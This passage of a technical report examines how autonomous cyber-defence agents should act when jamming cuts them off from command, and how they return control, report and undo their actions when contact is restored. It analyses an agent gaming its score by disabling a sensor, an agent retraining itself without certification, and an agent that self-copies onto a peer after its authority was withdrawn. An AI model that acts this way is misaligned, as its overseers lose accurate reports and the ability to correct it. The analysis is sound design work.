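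McAfee withdrew the update from its corporate servers within about five hours, but that did not help machines that had already installed it. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) explains that McAfee's central console had helped spread the faulty update but could not undo the damage, because the affected computers were offline. Technicians had to repair most of them on site. In IEEE Spectrum's report, one executive estimated that each repair would take 30 minutes. At that rate, repairing Michigan's 8,000 computers would have taken 4,000 hours. McAfee later released a tool that looked for a spare copy of the missing system file on the machine, according to ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*. An isolated agent could use the same method.

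Quarantine is normally reversible, but quarantining this file disabled the network connection that administrators needed to reverse it. The harm of a mistaken quarantine was therefore closer to that of wiping the host. If this harm, H, is 300 instead of 40, the agent should keep redirecting until the probability passes 94%.

Microsoft's mistake in January 2023 did less damage per file but was harder to undo completely. A rule in its Defender security software, meant to block certain actions by Office macros, began deleting Windows shortcuts. Woodgate (2023) acknowledged the error for Microsoft in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*. The deletions started at 08:51 UTC on 13 January, and Microsoft finished releasing a fix at 18:03, according to the incident notice posted by AppRiver (2023). The fix prevented further deletions but did not restore the shortcuts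 already deleted.

Microsoft then published scripts that recreated shortcuts for "a significant sub-set" of the affected applications. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that administrators complained the scripts missed many programs and made new shortcuts instead of restoring the old ones. Microsoft closed the incident on 19 January. Computers that ran the rule in audit mode, which only records what the rule would have blocked, did not lose any shortcuts.

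Better thresholds would probably not have prevented either incident, because the software treated a match with its rule as almost certain proof. An isolated agent with a faulty rule would do the same. However, it could detect when a new rule flags a file that has sat unchanged on the host for years, which is a good reason to doubt the rule.

The authority table requires an exact match with known malware before deletion, and "exact match" also needs a strict definition. According to 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), a blog post about a session with a McAfee engineer, McAfee's virus definition was not specific enough to distinguish the virus from the genuine file. An exact match should therefore mean that the cryptographic hash of the whole file is on the list of known malware. This hash is a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does.

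### Protected files and limits on spread

The threshold formula assumes that the agent's probabilities are roughly right, so the designer also needs limits that work when those probabilities are badly wrong. One such limit is a list of protected files that the agent may never quarantine or delete. McAfee planned such a list for critical system files after the 2010 incident, according to 404 Tech Support.

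The drawback is that malware can hide in a protected file, and the virus McAfee was hunting did attack system programs. The list should still allow the agent to redirect the file's traffic, or to replace the file with a verified copy while the vehicle is stationary. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that adding a check that can only block disruptive actions never increases the rate of mistaken ones under normal conditions. This result is almost true by definition, and it doesn't account for the attacks that the check lets through.

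The agent also needs a limit on how many hosts it disrupts at once, because disrupting several together can do more harm than the sum of disrupting each alone. Suppose a new rule flags the same file on all six of a vehicle's hosts, and there is a 70% chance that all six are infected and a 30% chance that all six are clean. Mistakenly quarantining the file on one host does 40 units of harm, but doing so on all six stops the vehicle, which does 1,000 units rather than 240.

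| Response | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Redirect on all six | 159 |
| Quarantine on one, redirect on five | 162.5 |
| Quarantine on all six, if harm simply added up | 180 |
| Quarantine on all six, allowing for the stopped vehicle | −48 |

If six agents each apply the formula to their own host, they will all choose quarantine, which is the worst response here. Kim and colleagues prevent this with a blocking budget, which limits how many subnetworks the defender can block at once, and they use it where blocking reduces the expected cost most. Hammar and Stadler allow at most k servers to be replaced at once and require at least 2f + 1 + k servers in total, where f is the number of compromised or crashed servers that the system must tolerate. If f and k are both 1, the system needs at least four servers. A vehicle with only one navigation host has no spare, so its agent should be more reluctant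 to quarantine anything on that host.

Limiting how quickly agents act allows time for mistakes to show. The agents on a vehicle could quarantine the file on one host, wait ten minutes to see whether an important service fails, and then move to the next host in an order fixed before the mission. If the file were malware, the sixth host would wait 50 minutes for the quarantine, but its traffic would already be going to a decoy.

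These limits don't stop a faulty rule from causing the same mistake once on every vehicle in a fleet. The command node has to prevent that before it loses contact, by sending new rules to a few vehicles first. On the rest, a new rule should be able to trigger redirection but not quarantine until the node confirms that the rule works. If jamming starts before the confirmation arrives, the rule stays restricted, and an agent can use nothing stronger than a decoy against malware that only the new rule can detect.

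## Handing back control when contact returns

When the jamming stops, an isolated agent has to account for what it did and start taking orders again. Its authority table stays the same, but the agent can again ask for approval to act outside the table, and people can correct its mistakes.

### The procedure

1. Authenticate the command node. The agent sends a fresh random number, which the node signs and returns. An adversary can't pass this check by replaying an old message, but a captor who holds the node's keys can.
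2. Stop starting new actions. The agent postpones any destructive action it has not begun, so that the node can assess a stable situation. It goes on containing threats, because otherwise an adversary could disarm it by restoring the link. The pause also needs a time limit, in case the link fails again.
3. Report. The agent sends a short summary and then its record. If the link drops halfway, the agent resumes from the last entry that the node acknowledged.
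4. Reconcile. The agent replaces its old map, schedules and software lists, and the node compares the agent's record with its own. The two may have made incompatible changes, such as the node moving a service to a host that the agent has just disconnected. Keeping whichever change is newer could leave the vehicle without the service, so a person should settle such conflicts.
5. Receive orders. The agent checks that each order is current and answers "will do" or "cannot do", as in the NATO design. Without that answer, a busy agent could drop an order unnoticed.
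6. Resume normal authority. The node renews the agent's lease and resets any limit on its actions. If the agent reset a limit of three quarantines by itself, an adversary who restored the link briefly every ten minutes could provoke 18 quarantines an hour.

### An enemy who restores the link

An adversary who has captured the command node may stop jamming so that the agent will receive the adversary's orders. Something similar happened to the medical technology company Stryker in March 2026. Attackers wiped tens of thousands of employee devices without malware (Paganini, 2026, *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*). Preliminary analysis in ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* indicates that they took over administrators' accounts, created new accounts with full control, and sent wipe commands through Microsoft Intune, a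 device management service. A source had described the same use of Intune to KrebsOnSecurity (2026) in the first days of the incident.

The commands came from the real management system, so checking their origin would not have helped. An agent that demands a second signature for any order beyond its authority table would refuse to wipe its host. But an attacker who controls that system may gain more from an order that looks harmless, such as "release the quarantined program". Orders that end containment should also need a second signature for the first hour or so after contact returns. This will sometimes keep a harmless program in quarantine longer.

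The agent's report is also useful to an attacker who has captured the command node, because it reveals what the agent noticed and which thresholds it uses. The agent should send only the summary until a second key-holder confirms that the node is still under friendly control.

### The action record

Kott and colleagues sketch a record containing timed actions, observations and a score for the resulting state. That is enough for a learning program, but a commander also needs to know why the agent acted and how to reverse the action. An entry for Blue-17's action against Red-35 might look like this, using the illustrative thresholds from earlier.

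| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 2, at 12 seconds |
| Observations | One alert about the program's traffic; no valid reply from the node or peers |
| Probabilities | Program malicious: 50%; link to node live: 20% |
| Rule applied | Redirect suspicious traffic if the probability exceeds 11% |
| Action | Redirect the program's traffic to a decoy |
| Result | Traffic reaches the decoy; no critical service has failed |
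| How to reverse it | Remove redirection rule 1 |
| Authority | Lease number, and the last order received |

The agent should record each action before taking it and add the result afterwards. If the device restarts before the agent adds the result, an entry without a result shows which action the agent needs to check. Kott and colleagues also want each action to be atomic, meaning it either finishes or has no effect.

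### Protecting the record

A phone may have no separate component to keep the record out of malware's reach, but software can at least make tampering evident. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) describes a method that Schneier and Kelsey published in 1999. The agent and the node start with the same secret key. For each entry, the agent computes a tag with the current key, derives the next key with a one-way function, and erases the old key. Malware that takes over at entry 500 can't work out the earlier keys, so it can't forge entries 1 to 499.

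An attacker who gains full control at entry 500 can still forge everything from that entry onwards. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, promise only to detect changes to entries written before the attacker gained full control. They also describe a truncation attack, in which the attacker deletes the latest entries and restores an older tag that matches what remains. Their system encrypts stored tags to prevent this. In their stress tests, other logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of the data, so malware might hide its traces by flooding the log with trivial events. The agent should therefore reserve log space for records of its own actions.

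Other devices can help protect the record. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a scheme in which a device sends a hash and timestamp for each entry to a trusted "notary" whenever its unreliable connection allows. The hashes form a chain, which exposes tampering with entries the device has not yet sent. The notary stores about 8 kilobytes an hour per device and can locate tampering to within a second. Another system on the vehicle could act as notary during isolation and would need about 96 kilobytes for 12 hours. The notary also issues receipts to devices involved in an event. Blue-23's device could use one to prove that Blue-17 had logged the overwriting of its code, even if someone later erased Blue-17's record.

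Bandwidth determines what the agent can send first. If its share of the radio link is 10 kilobits a second, a hundred entries of 300 bytes take 24 seconds to send, while a 50-megabyte traffic capture takes 11 hours. The agent should therefore send the entries and hold the raw evidence until the node requests it.

The node can check a single piece of evidence with a Merkle tree. The agent hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one "root" hash is left, which a security chip can protect. To verify one item, the node needs only the item, the root and the hashes along the path between them. In Yağız and colleagues' tests with 10,000 log entries, such a proof averaged 1,006 bytes, which would take 0.8 seconds to send.

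An agent's storage may run out before contact returns. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, warn that fielded devices may discard useful data before returning from a mission. The designer should set the order in which the agent deletes data, starting with raw traffic that led to no action.

### Late and conflicting orders

An order can be genuine and still be wrong by the time it arrives. Four checks catch different problems.

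| Check | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | Repeated, missing or out-of-sequence orders | A new order may rest on old information |
| Last record entry the node had seen | Orders written before the agent acted | The agent must judge whether its action matters to the order |
| Expiry time | Orders that spent too long in transit | Needs a reliable clock |
| Fencing token | Orders from a commander who no longer has control | Works only once the agent has seen the newer token |

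A fencing token is a number that increases each time control passes to a new holder. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that leases the right to change a file and receives token 33. The program then freezes for so long that its lease expires, and a second program gets token 34 and changes the file. When the first program resumes and tries to write, the storage server rejects the write because it has already accepted a higher token.

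Whatever receives a command has to check the token, because a program that checks its lease just before writing could still freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay the message, as when packets on GitHub's network took about 90 seconds to arrive. Blue-17 should check the token on orders it receives, and the software managing Blue-23's device should check the token before letting Blue-17 change anything there.

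The standards body OASIS publishes OpenC2, a standard language for commanding cyber defences. An OpenC2 command can include details such as a date, time or duration, and the language defines a response that acknowledges the command. A designer who uses OpenC2 would also need to send the token and the last entry seen.

The timeline below continues the Blue-17 scenario, with invented times. It assumes that a relay stores the node's messages during the jamming, that Blue-17 had authority to copy itself, and that Blue-17 quarantined Blue-23's code rather than destroying it. Blue-C2 starts with token 7.

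| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | Blue-C2 sends order 41: leave the suspect program alone. It expires at 34 seconds |
| 12 | Blue-17 redirects the program's traffic (entry 2) |
| 20 | Blue-C2 sends order 42: agents may no longer copy themselves |
| 28–28.3 | Blue-17 quarantines Blue-23's code and copies itself onto the device (entries 4 and 5) |
| 60 | The jamming ends; Blue-17 sends Blue-C2 a random number |
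| 61 | Blue-C2 returns it signed, with order 43: ask Blue-23 for its logs. Blue-C2 has seen only entry 1 |
| 62 | Blue-17 sends its report |
| 65 | Blue-17 rejects order 41 as expired, accepts order 42, and answers "cannot do" to order 43 |
| 70 | Blue-C2 has read the report and sends order 44, with a second signature: keep the redirection and restore Blue-23 |
| 75 | The enemy captures Blue-C2; headquarters gives command to a backup, Blue-C3, with token 8 |
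| 80 | Blue-C3 contacts Blue-17, which authenticates it and stores token 8 |
| 85 | Order 45 arrives with Blue-C2's valid signature and token 7: release the program. Blue-17 refuses |

Order 42 withdrew Blue-17's authority to copy itself 8.3 seconds before Blue-17 did so, but the order arrived too late to stop it. Blue-17 acted within the authority it had received, and the commander had accepted the risk of such a delay by granting a lease. A withdrawal should take effect when it arrives. The agent should then list everything it did under that authority after the order was written, so the commander can choose what to reverse. Anyone who suspects the agent of ignoring the order can check the delivery time in the relay's log.

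Between 75 and 80 seconds, the token would not have stopped an order from the captured node, but requiring a second signature would still have protected Blue-17 against an order to release the program. The gap would have lasted longer if the enemy had jammed Blue-C3, so a node's right to command should expire. A captured node could also invent token 1,000 and lock out every legitimate successor, so headquarters should sign each token with a key that the nodes don't hold.

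If two commanders each take charge of half a convoy and issue themselves token 8, the tokens can't settle which of them is in command. Kleppmann thinks that generating tokens reliably probably requires a consensus algorithm, and two halves that can't communicate can't reach consensus. Headquarters should therefore rank the possible commanders before the mission. When the halves meet, agents take new orders from the higher-ranked commander and leave existing containment in place until that commander reviews it.

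### Undoing what the agent did

Even an action that the agent can reverse usually leaves some loss behind.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect traffic | Remove the redirection | Messages that went to the decoy |
| Suspend a process | Resume it | Open connections and missed deadlines |
| Quarantine a program | Restore the file and its settings | Hours of service; evidence in memory |
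| Delete a file | Install a clean copy | The suspect file, unless the agent kept a copy |
| Reinstall firmware | Often impossible | The old firmware and any trace of malware in it |
| Warn a peer | Send a retraction | Whatever the peer did in the meantime |

The agent should normally undo its actions in reverse order, because later ones may depend on earlier ones. In the timeline, it has to remove its own copy before Blue-23's code can run again. If Blue-17 had destroyed that code, nobody could restore it or find out whether Blue-23 had been compromised. Investigators should copy such evidence before anyone restores the service, unless the vehicle needs it immediately.

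Lifting a quarantine is a new decision with its own risks. Suppose releasing real malware would do 60 units of harm, and keeping a harmless program in quarantine for another hour, while a person checks it, would do 2. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is better when

p × 60 > (1 − p) × 2,

where p is the probability that the program is malicious. That is true whenever p exceeds 3.2%. An agent should therefore lift few quarantines by itself, even though it needed a much higher probability to impose them. If the program is a navigation service on a moving vehicle and an hour without it would do 40 units of harm, the limit rises to 40%. After release, the agent can keep the program's traffic going to the decoy for a while in case the decision was wrong.

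### Learning from the episode

De Lucia and colleagues want agents to store compressed details of attacks and outcomes, and upload them to a central repository when bandwidth allows. The designer can use these details to correct the timeouts and thresholds.

The node's log matters as much as the agent's when setting timeouts. Blue-C2 replied 3.78 seconds after Blue-17's request, but Blue-17 had turned to its peers after 2.78 seconds. Even on a clear link, Blue-17 would have stopped waiting a second too early. A pattern of slow replies might justify a new timeout, but a single one does not. Agents should also log late replies, because counting only those that arrive in time makes the node look faster than it is.

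Before anyone changes a threshold, reviewers should check whether the agent's probabilities were accurate. If the agent gave 20 programs an 80% probability of being malicious, about 4 should turn out to be harmless. If 12 do, the estimates are too high, and the designer should correct them first.

De Lucia and colleagues also propose rewarding successful courses of action, such as Blue-17's response to Red-35. In one method that Kott and colleagues sketch, an agent looks for a past episode that began with the two actions it has just taken. If that episode ended with a value of 0.83 and the agent requires at least 0.75, it repeats the remaining actions, so it can base a plan on a single good result.

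This is risky because the result may not show that the program was malicious, since Red-35's traffic would have stopped reaching its destination either way. If Blue-17 rewards the whole episode, it may also learn to overwrite a peer's code after one bad signature. Kott and colleagues give a deliberately simple scoring rule that subtracts points for each sign of enemy activity. An agent could improve its score under that rule by disabling the sensor that reports those signs. An adversary could also sacrifice some low-value malware to teach the agent a response it plans to exploit later.

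A single success is weak evidence that a plan works, even when the success is genuine. At 95% confidence, one success rules out only success rates below 5%, while 20 successes in 20 independent trials rule out rates below about 86%. The trials also need correct labels, and Kott, Thomas and colleagues note that operational data are almost always unlabelled and incomplete. A reviewer therefore has to establish whether each program was malicious and what harm the agent's response caused.

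Kott and colleagues describe three options for learning during a mission: none, gathering information without changing the agent's behaviour, and full learning. The second is best for an isolated agent, because people can review the episode after contact returns and developers can then retrain the agent. Kott and colleagues point out that training produces a different agent, and they call for new ways to certify it. An agent that retrained itself while its vehicle's communications were jammed would skip this certification.

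## Testing how the agent behaves when cut off

An isolated agent's timeouts, thresholds and authority table are based on estimates, so its developers should test them with the link down before anyone relies on them. In the published trials closest to this situation, most agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many attempts, it adjusts its choices to increase its total reward.

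### A drone swarm without a command node

The CAGE challenges are public competitions for defensive agents. Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023) entered the third challenge and describe it in *Canaries and Whistles*. It simulates 18 drones that relay messages for people on the ground. Every drone left the factory with dormant malware, which activates at random. Once active, the malware expels the defensive agent from its drone and may spread to neighbours, flood the network, block traffic or intercept messages. Each defensive agent sees its own drone and a little of those within radio range, and it can broadcast 16 bits to them at every step. The team loses a point for each message that fails or that the malware intercepts, and the worst possible score is −9,000.

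| Defence | Average score over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| No malware present | −355 |
| Expert-written and trained agents together | −1,488 |
| Expert-written agents | −1,578 |
| Trained agents that exchange messages | −6,745 |
| Trained agents without messages | −7,618 |
| No defence | −8,292 |

In the expert-written protocol, each healthy drone broadcasts its identity number, called a canary, at every step. If a neighbour's canary stops, the agent assumes malware has taken over that drone. It broadcasts a warning, called a whistle, which other drones pass on, and then tries to block and retake the silent drone. The best team had 7 of these expert agents and 11 trained agents. Hicks and colleagues trained agents by gradually adding them to a swarm of experts, and stopped at 14 trained agents because scores then began to fall.

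Two cruder rules did no better than no defence. Retaking drones at random scored −8,310, and blocking any neighbour suspected of malicious activity scored −8,312. In this simulation, forceful action helped little without good information about where the malware was.

This challenge has no command node, so each drone is much like an isolated agent with peers. But the protocol treats a drone as infected when its canary does not arrive, which is safe only because nobody in the simulation jams the canaries. On a radio network that loses 30% of messages at random, a drone with five neighbours would miss at least one canary in 83% of steps (1 − 0.7⁵), and each miss could trigger a whistle against a healthy drone. The simulated malware also never forges a canary, whereas Hicks and colleagues expect real attackers to turn such protocols against the defenders.

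### Five defenders on a base network

The next competition was set on the network of a military base. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, explains that the organisers wanted to know whether a team of learning agents could protect a network too large for a single agent. The rules are in *CAGE Challenge 4*, published in 2024 by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

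Five agents each guard one part of the network. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that has no defender, so the team can never expel it completely. An agent can analyse a host or set up a decoy in two steps, or remove malicious processes in three. Restoring a host to a known good state takes five steps, during which its users can't work. Simulated users trigger false alerts in about 1% of their actions. The team loses points when users can't work or the attacker disrupts a service, and a single failure in the most important zone can lose the team 10 points.

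The mission has three phases with different communication rules. In the second phase, one operational zone disconnects from every other network, and in the third phase a different zone does. These rules apply to users' traffic. According to TTCP, some defenders can still send each other one-byte messages regardless of the firewall policy, so the challenge does not fully test isolation. It also has no command node for the agents to lose. The challenge tests whether agents adapt when connection rules change, which is useful to know, but adapting is easier than working alone.

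A defender that does nothing scores about −6,593. In November 2026, Rice, Park and Kwasinski audited the benchmark in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* and re-ran the two best-known defenders with public code. KEEP, which learned its whole policy, averaged −191. H-MARL Expert, which uses an expert-written rule to choose among several trained policies, averaged −131. A version of H-MARL that learned how to choose scored −182. In both challenges, combining expert rules with training did better than training alone. The comparison is not quite complete, because KEEP came fifth in the competition and none of the four teams above it released its code.

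### Reading the scores

A total score doesn't show how often a defender disrupted a healthy host. Rice and colleagues count a restore as correct if the attacker was still on the host just before the restore finished. By that criterion, 45.6% of KEEP's roughly 77 restores per episode were correct, and about 42 hit a host with no attacker on it. Choosing hosts at random would have been right 18.9% of the time, so KEEP had useful information. If a restore also counts as correct whenever the host had been named in an earlier alert, KEEP's figure rises to 71.6%. Reports of a defender's accuracy should therefore include the criterion and the number of actions.

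Those 42 mistakes would matter far more on an isolated vehicle than in the simulator, where each restore loses the team one point, plus whatever its users lose while the host is down. Restoring a host resembles the wipe that the authority table forbids, and a vehicle may not have a good copy of everything it would lose.

The audit also found that the simulator silently discards any order that reaches a busy agent. If the order is a restore, the team still loses the point. KEEP and H-MARL check whether an agent is busy before giving it an order, but orders from an outside supervisor bypass that check. Rice and colleagues tested this with a supervising program that could see exactly which hosts the attacker held and ordered restores on them. The table shows how the supervisor changed each defender's score.

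| Delivery of the supervisor's orders | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Sent immediately | −12.8 | −24.3 |
| Held until the agent is idle | +12.5 | +3.3 |
| Difference | 25.3 | 27.6 |

Avoiding the penalty for discarded restores accounts for 11.9 points of the first difference and 20.6 of the second. The gain of 3.3 is too small to distinguish from zero.

A researcher who sent the orders immediately would have concluded that a supervisor with perfect information makes the defenders perform worse. Similarly, a trial of isolation could wrongly suggest that losing the command node does no harm, if the node's orders never took effect in the first place. Recording the "will do" and "cannot do" replies in the NATO design would expose this problem.

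Small differences between scores also mean little. Two runs of the same KEEP policy on the same 100 network scenarios differed by up to 14.9 points, because the policy chooses partly at random. The top two entries in the competition were only 4.65 points apart. Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its training program and got scores of −190, −219 and −317. About 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert come from the penalty for restores.

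Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found that the usual scores also miss some compromises, because the simulator records none if the attacker takes a host and the defender restores it within the same time step. They count the largest number of compromised hosts at any point in the step, and report the average of the worst 5% of results as well as the overall average. In one of their two simulators, the best agents had trained on a very simple reward that gave a point when no host was compromised and took one away when all were. These agents did better on average than agents trained on an elaborate list of penalties.

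### Agents that depend on messages

Three studies look at what defensive agents gain by exchanging messages. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) uses DIAL, a method in which agents learn what to send while learning how to act. Each agent guards one subnet and sends a single bit. The comparison method, QMIX, uses information about the whole network instead.

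| Test | DIAL | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 95% of threats detected | −4.9 | −4.2 |
| Small network with more actions, 50% detected | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| The same, with users who cause false alarms | −18.4 | −32.7 |
| Large network | −26.4 | −43.4 |

Messages longer than one bit didn't improve the results. But two features of the design would probably cause trouble under jamming. An agent with nothing to report sends nothing, so a jammed warning looks like an all-clear. In the harder tests, an agent is allowed to analyse a host only after it has detected a threat itself or received a message. When its own detector misses the threat, which happens half the time, a jammer that blocks the message also stops the agent from investigating. The canary protocol has the opposite weakness, because jamming makes healthy drones look infected.

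Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah (2026), in *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used CommFormer, which also learns which agents should send messages to which others. On a network of six hosts, it learned nearly four times as fast as DIAL and had a slightly better average reward during training, −6.5 against −7.9. Popa and colleagues then put an agent on every host, each able to see only its own machine, and added a firewall agent that could see only which subnets were blocked. Some host agents analysed and restored their machines based only on peers' messages. This reliance on messages helps while the network is working, but the firewall agent would have almost no information to act on if its messages stopped, and a captured peer might be able to trigger needless restores.

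In the third study, *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) designed the agents' messages by hand. They formed teams of language-model agents, teams of trained KEEP agents and mixed teams for CAGE Challenge 4. Each one-byte message uses five bits to show which agents' networks suspicious activity came from, two for the severity of any compromise and one for whether the sender is busy. Across several attackers, the trained teams scored an average of −493 and the language-model teams −2,547.

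These results are weak evidence about today's language models. Castro and colleagues ran only two episodes per setting, and the all-language-model teams used GPT-4o-mini, a small model far behind current ones. The language-model agents also sometimes misread which peer a message described. In one mixed-team episode, 101 of the language-model agent's 499 decisions were of a kind where it typically ordered an analysis while still setting up a decoy. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards such orders.

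None of the three studies blocks messages after training, so they don't show how far performance would fall if the link failed. The drone results don't either, because the team without messages had trained without them from the start. Agents that have learned to rely on messages could do worse than agents that never had them. Researchers could test this fairly easily by blocking trained agents' messages for part of each episode. They should also train a second team on an unreliable link, with a signal for "no message received" that differs from "nothing to report".

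### A two-hour attack on 37 machines

Simulators leave out a lot of what happens on a working network. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, from September 2026, tested agents on a cyber range, a network of virtual machines built for exercises. An automated attacker had two hours to break into 37 machines. In some of the 134 episodes, simulated users sent emails and opened files during the attack. Every 30 seconds, the defending agent checked for new alerts and could turn off a machine or cut its traffic to other subnets. The researchers added the harm from the attack to the disruption from the defence. The table gives the average total for episodes with users, where lower is better.

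| Defender | Attacker on the shortest route | Attacker that explores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false and missed alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Doing nothing was better than any of the automated defenders against the attacker on the shortest route. That attacker reached few valuable machines, and the agents did more harm by responding to false alarms than they prevented. The better trained agent reduced the harm from the attack by 1,228 units but caused 4,157 units of disruption. An attack would have to do about 3.4 times as much harm for that agent to break even.

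Against the exploring attacker, the better agent did better than doing nothing, although its results varied widely. The only difference between the two trained agents was that one was trained with detection errors, with 1% of alerts wrong in each direction. Including these errors cut the total by more than half in the first column and by 40% in the second. Developers of isolated agents should therefore train them with realistic detection errors, including those that jamming causes.

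People did best against the exploring attacker because they ignored most false alarms. Only five people were tested, all with experience reading logs, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the gap is large, which suggests that losing access to a human analyst could be a serious handicap.

The trial provides less evidence about isolation itself, because the researchers varied the users, the attacker and the machines present, but not the link. Their defender was also a central program that collected alerts from the whole network, which makes it more like a command node than an agent on one host. Both of its actions were reversible, so the trial compared inaction with containment but did not test destructive actions.

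### Drones with and without a commander

The closest trial to losing a command node involves physical rather than cyber defence. In an October 2026 simulation by Ullah and colleagues, four drones try to stop two or four intruders from entering an area within 40 seconds. A language model makes the decisions for each drone or for the whole team. The researchers compared a commander that assigns every task, a consensus team whose members bid for tasks and agree on who takes each one, and independent drones that each choose their own task.

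In the episodes without false reports, intruders got through 32% of the time against the commander's team, 29% against the independent drones and 15% against the consensus team. The next table shows how a worse network changed these rates, in percentage points.

| Network problem | Commander | Consensus | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random message loss | 2 or less | 2 or less | 2 or less |
| Burst loss at the same average rate | +10 | 0 | +8 |
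| One captured drone reports false positions | +12 | +5 | +3 |
| Short radio range | +18 | −2 | +12 |

The commander's team suffered most, but the estimates are rough. Only its rise under short radio range is clearly above zero, with a 95% interval from 1 to 36 points. At that range it suffered most even though its drones formed a single connected network 61% of the time, compared with 14% for the consensus team. This is probably because the commander needs both reports and orders to get through, while a cut-off member of the consensus team can still act on its own bids.

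The consensus team became less coordinated. At short range, two or more of its drones had the same task in 27% of checks, compared with none on a perfect network. But its breach rate barely changed. This supports giving defensive agents a simple rule for dividing work that still produces usable assignments when messages fail.

A separate test varied how much freedom the model had. With the low-cost model, giving each drone more control over how it valued its tasks raised the consensus team's breach rate from 15% to 53%. With the same freedom, four intruders and a perfect network, intruders got past a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in 7 of 30 episodes, compared with 23 of 30 for the low-cost model. These results are a reason to keep an isolated agent's authority narrow, because it has to use whatever model fits on its device.

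The simulation never cuts the commander off completely, and it drops messages at random rather than according to an enemy's plan. It also pauses while the language models respond, and every drone always knows where its teammates are. These simplifications each make a bad network less damaging than it would be in the field.

### The trial that is missing

None of the trials described here cuts agents off from a command node and compares holding, containing and remediating. A suitable trial could start in a simulator with the six-host vehicle from the NATO design and a command node that knows about planned maintenance and attacks elsewhere. It should compare five policies:

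1. Hold and record.
2. Contain only.
3. Remediate fully.
4. Contain when connected, but also delete when isolated.
5. Contain when connected, but only record when isolated.

The last two test whether the agent's authority should change when the link fails. All five should use the same detector and the same estimates of infection, so that any difference in results comes from what the agent is allowed to do.

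| Factor | Starting condition | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Length of outage | 10 minutes | None, 10 seconds, 12 hours, 3 days |
| Timing of jamming | Random | Starts when the agent asks a question; chosen by an attacker that knows the policy |
| Harmless events | Ordinary work with some false alerts | Maintenance moved during the outage; a genuine program made to look infected |
| Peers | All honest | One captured peer with valid keys; one captured peer plus a command node captured before contact returns |

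A fixed attacker might happen to favour one defence policy, so the researchers should train a separate attacker against each policy. Each attacker should have limited jamming time and be free to choose between real malware and bait. Some attackers should be weak, because the cyber-range results show that inaction can be the best response to a weak attack. Half the episodes should contain no malware, because these show most clearly the harm the agent does by itself.

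The researchers should report these measures separately before combining them into a score:

- **Harm from the attack:** how long the attacker controls each host, including compromises that begin and end within one time step.
- **Harm to healthy hosts:** minutes of lost service on hosts the attacker never reached, and any software or data lost for good.
- **Mistaken actions:** the number and share of actions against harmless programs, judged by the true state when the agent decided.
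- **Work left behind:** the hours people need to repair the vehicle after contact returns.
- **Orders:** how many the node sent, and how many the agent received, accepted and carried out.

For each measure, they should give the average and the worst 5% of episodes.

In the audit, the difference in an episode's score between identical runs of KEEP had a standard deviation of 62 to 101 points. This suggests that measuring an average difference to within 5 points at 95% confidence would take between about 590 paired episodes, (1.96 × 62 / 5)², and about 1,570. A thousand is a reasonable starting number.

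Testing every combination of factors would take a lot of computing time. The researchers could instead test the starting condition, the ten variations one at a time, and one condition in which the attacker controls everything. Running five policies for 1,000 episodes in each condition would total 60,000 episodes. CAGE Challenge 4 requires entries to complete 100 episodes within three hours on a modest server. At that pace, the trial would take 1,800 hours on one server, or two and a half days on 30, not counting training. If any policy is trained, the researchers should train it several times and report every result, given how much KEEP's results varied.

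The trial could prove the case for containment wrong. In the earlier example, contained malware does 2 units of harm an hour and a wrong deletion does 70 in total, so containment has the smaller worst loss only for the first 35 hours. Full remediation should therefore overtake containment somewhere between the 12-hour and three-day outages. If full remediation already does better after ten minutes, the example has underestimated how often containment fails. If holding does best even against strong attackers, the detector is too poor for the agent to act on.

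The researchers should then repeat the most important comparisons on a cyber range. Each episode in the 2026 range trial took two and a half hours, including half an hour for the network to settle. Running each of the five policies for 30 episodes under each of two conditions would take 750 hours, or about a month on one copy of the network. They should finish with a few runs using real radios and a real jammer, because the timeouts depend on the pattern of message loss, and the simulated pattern may be wrong.
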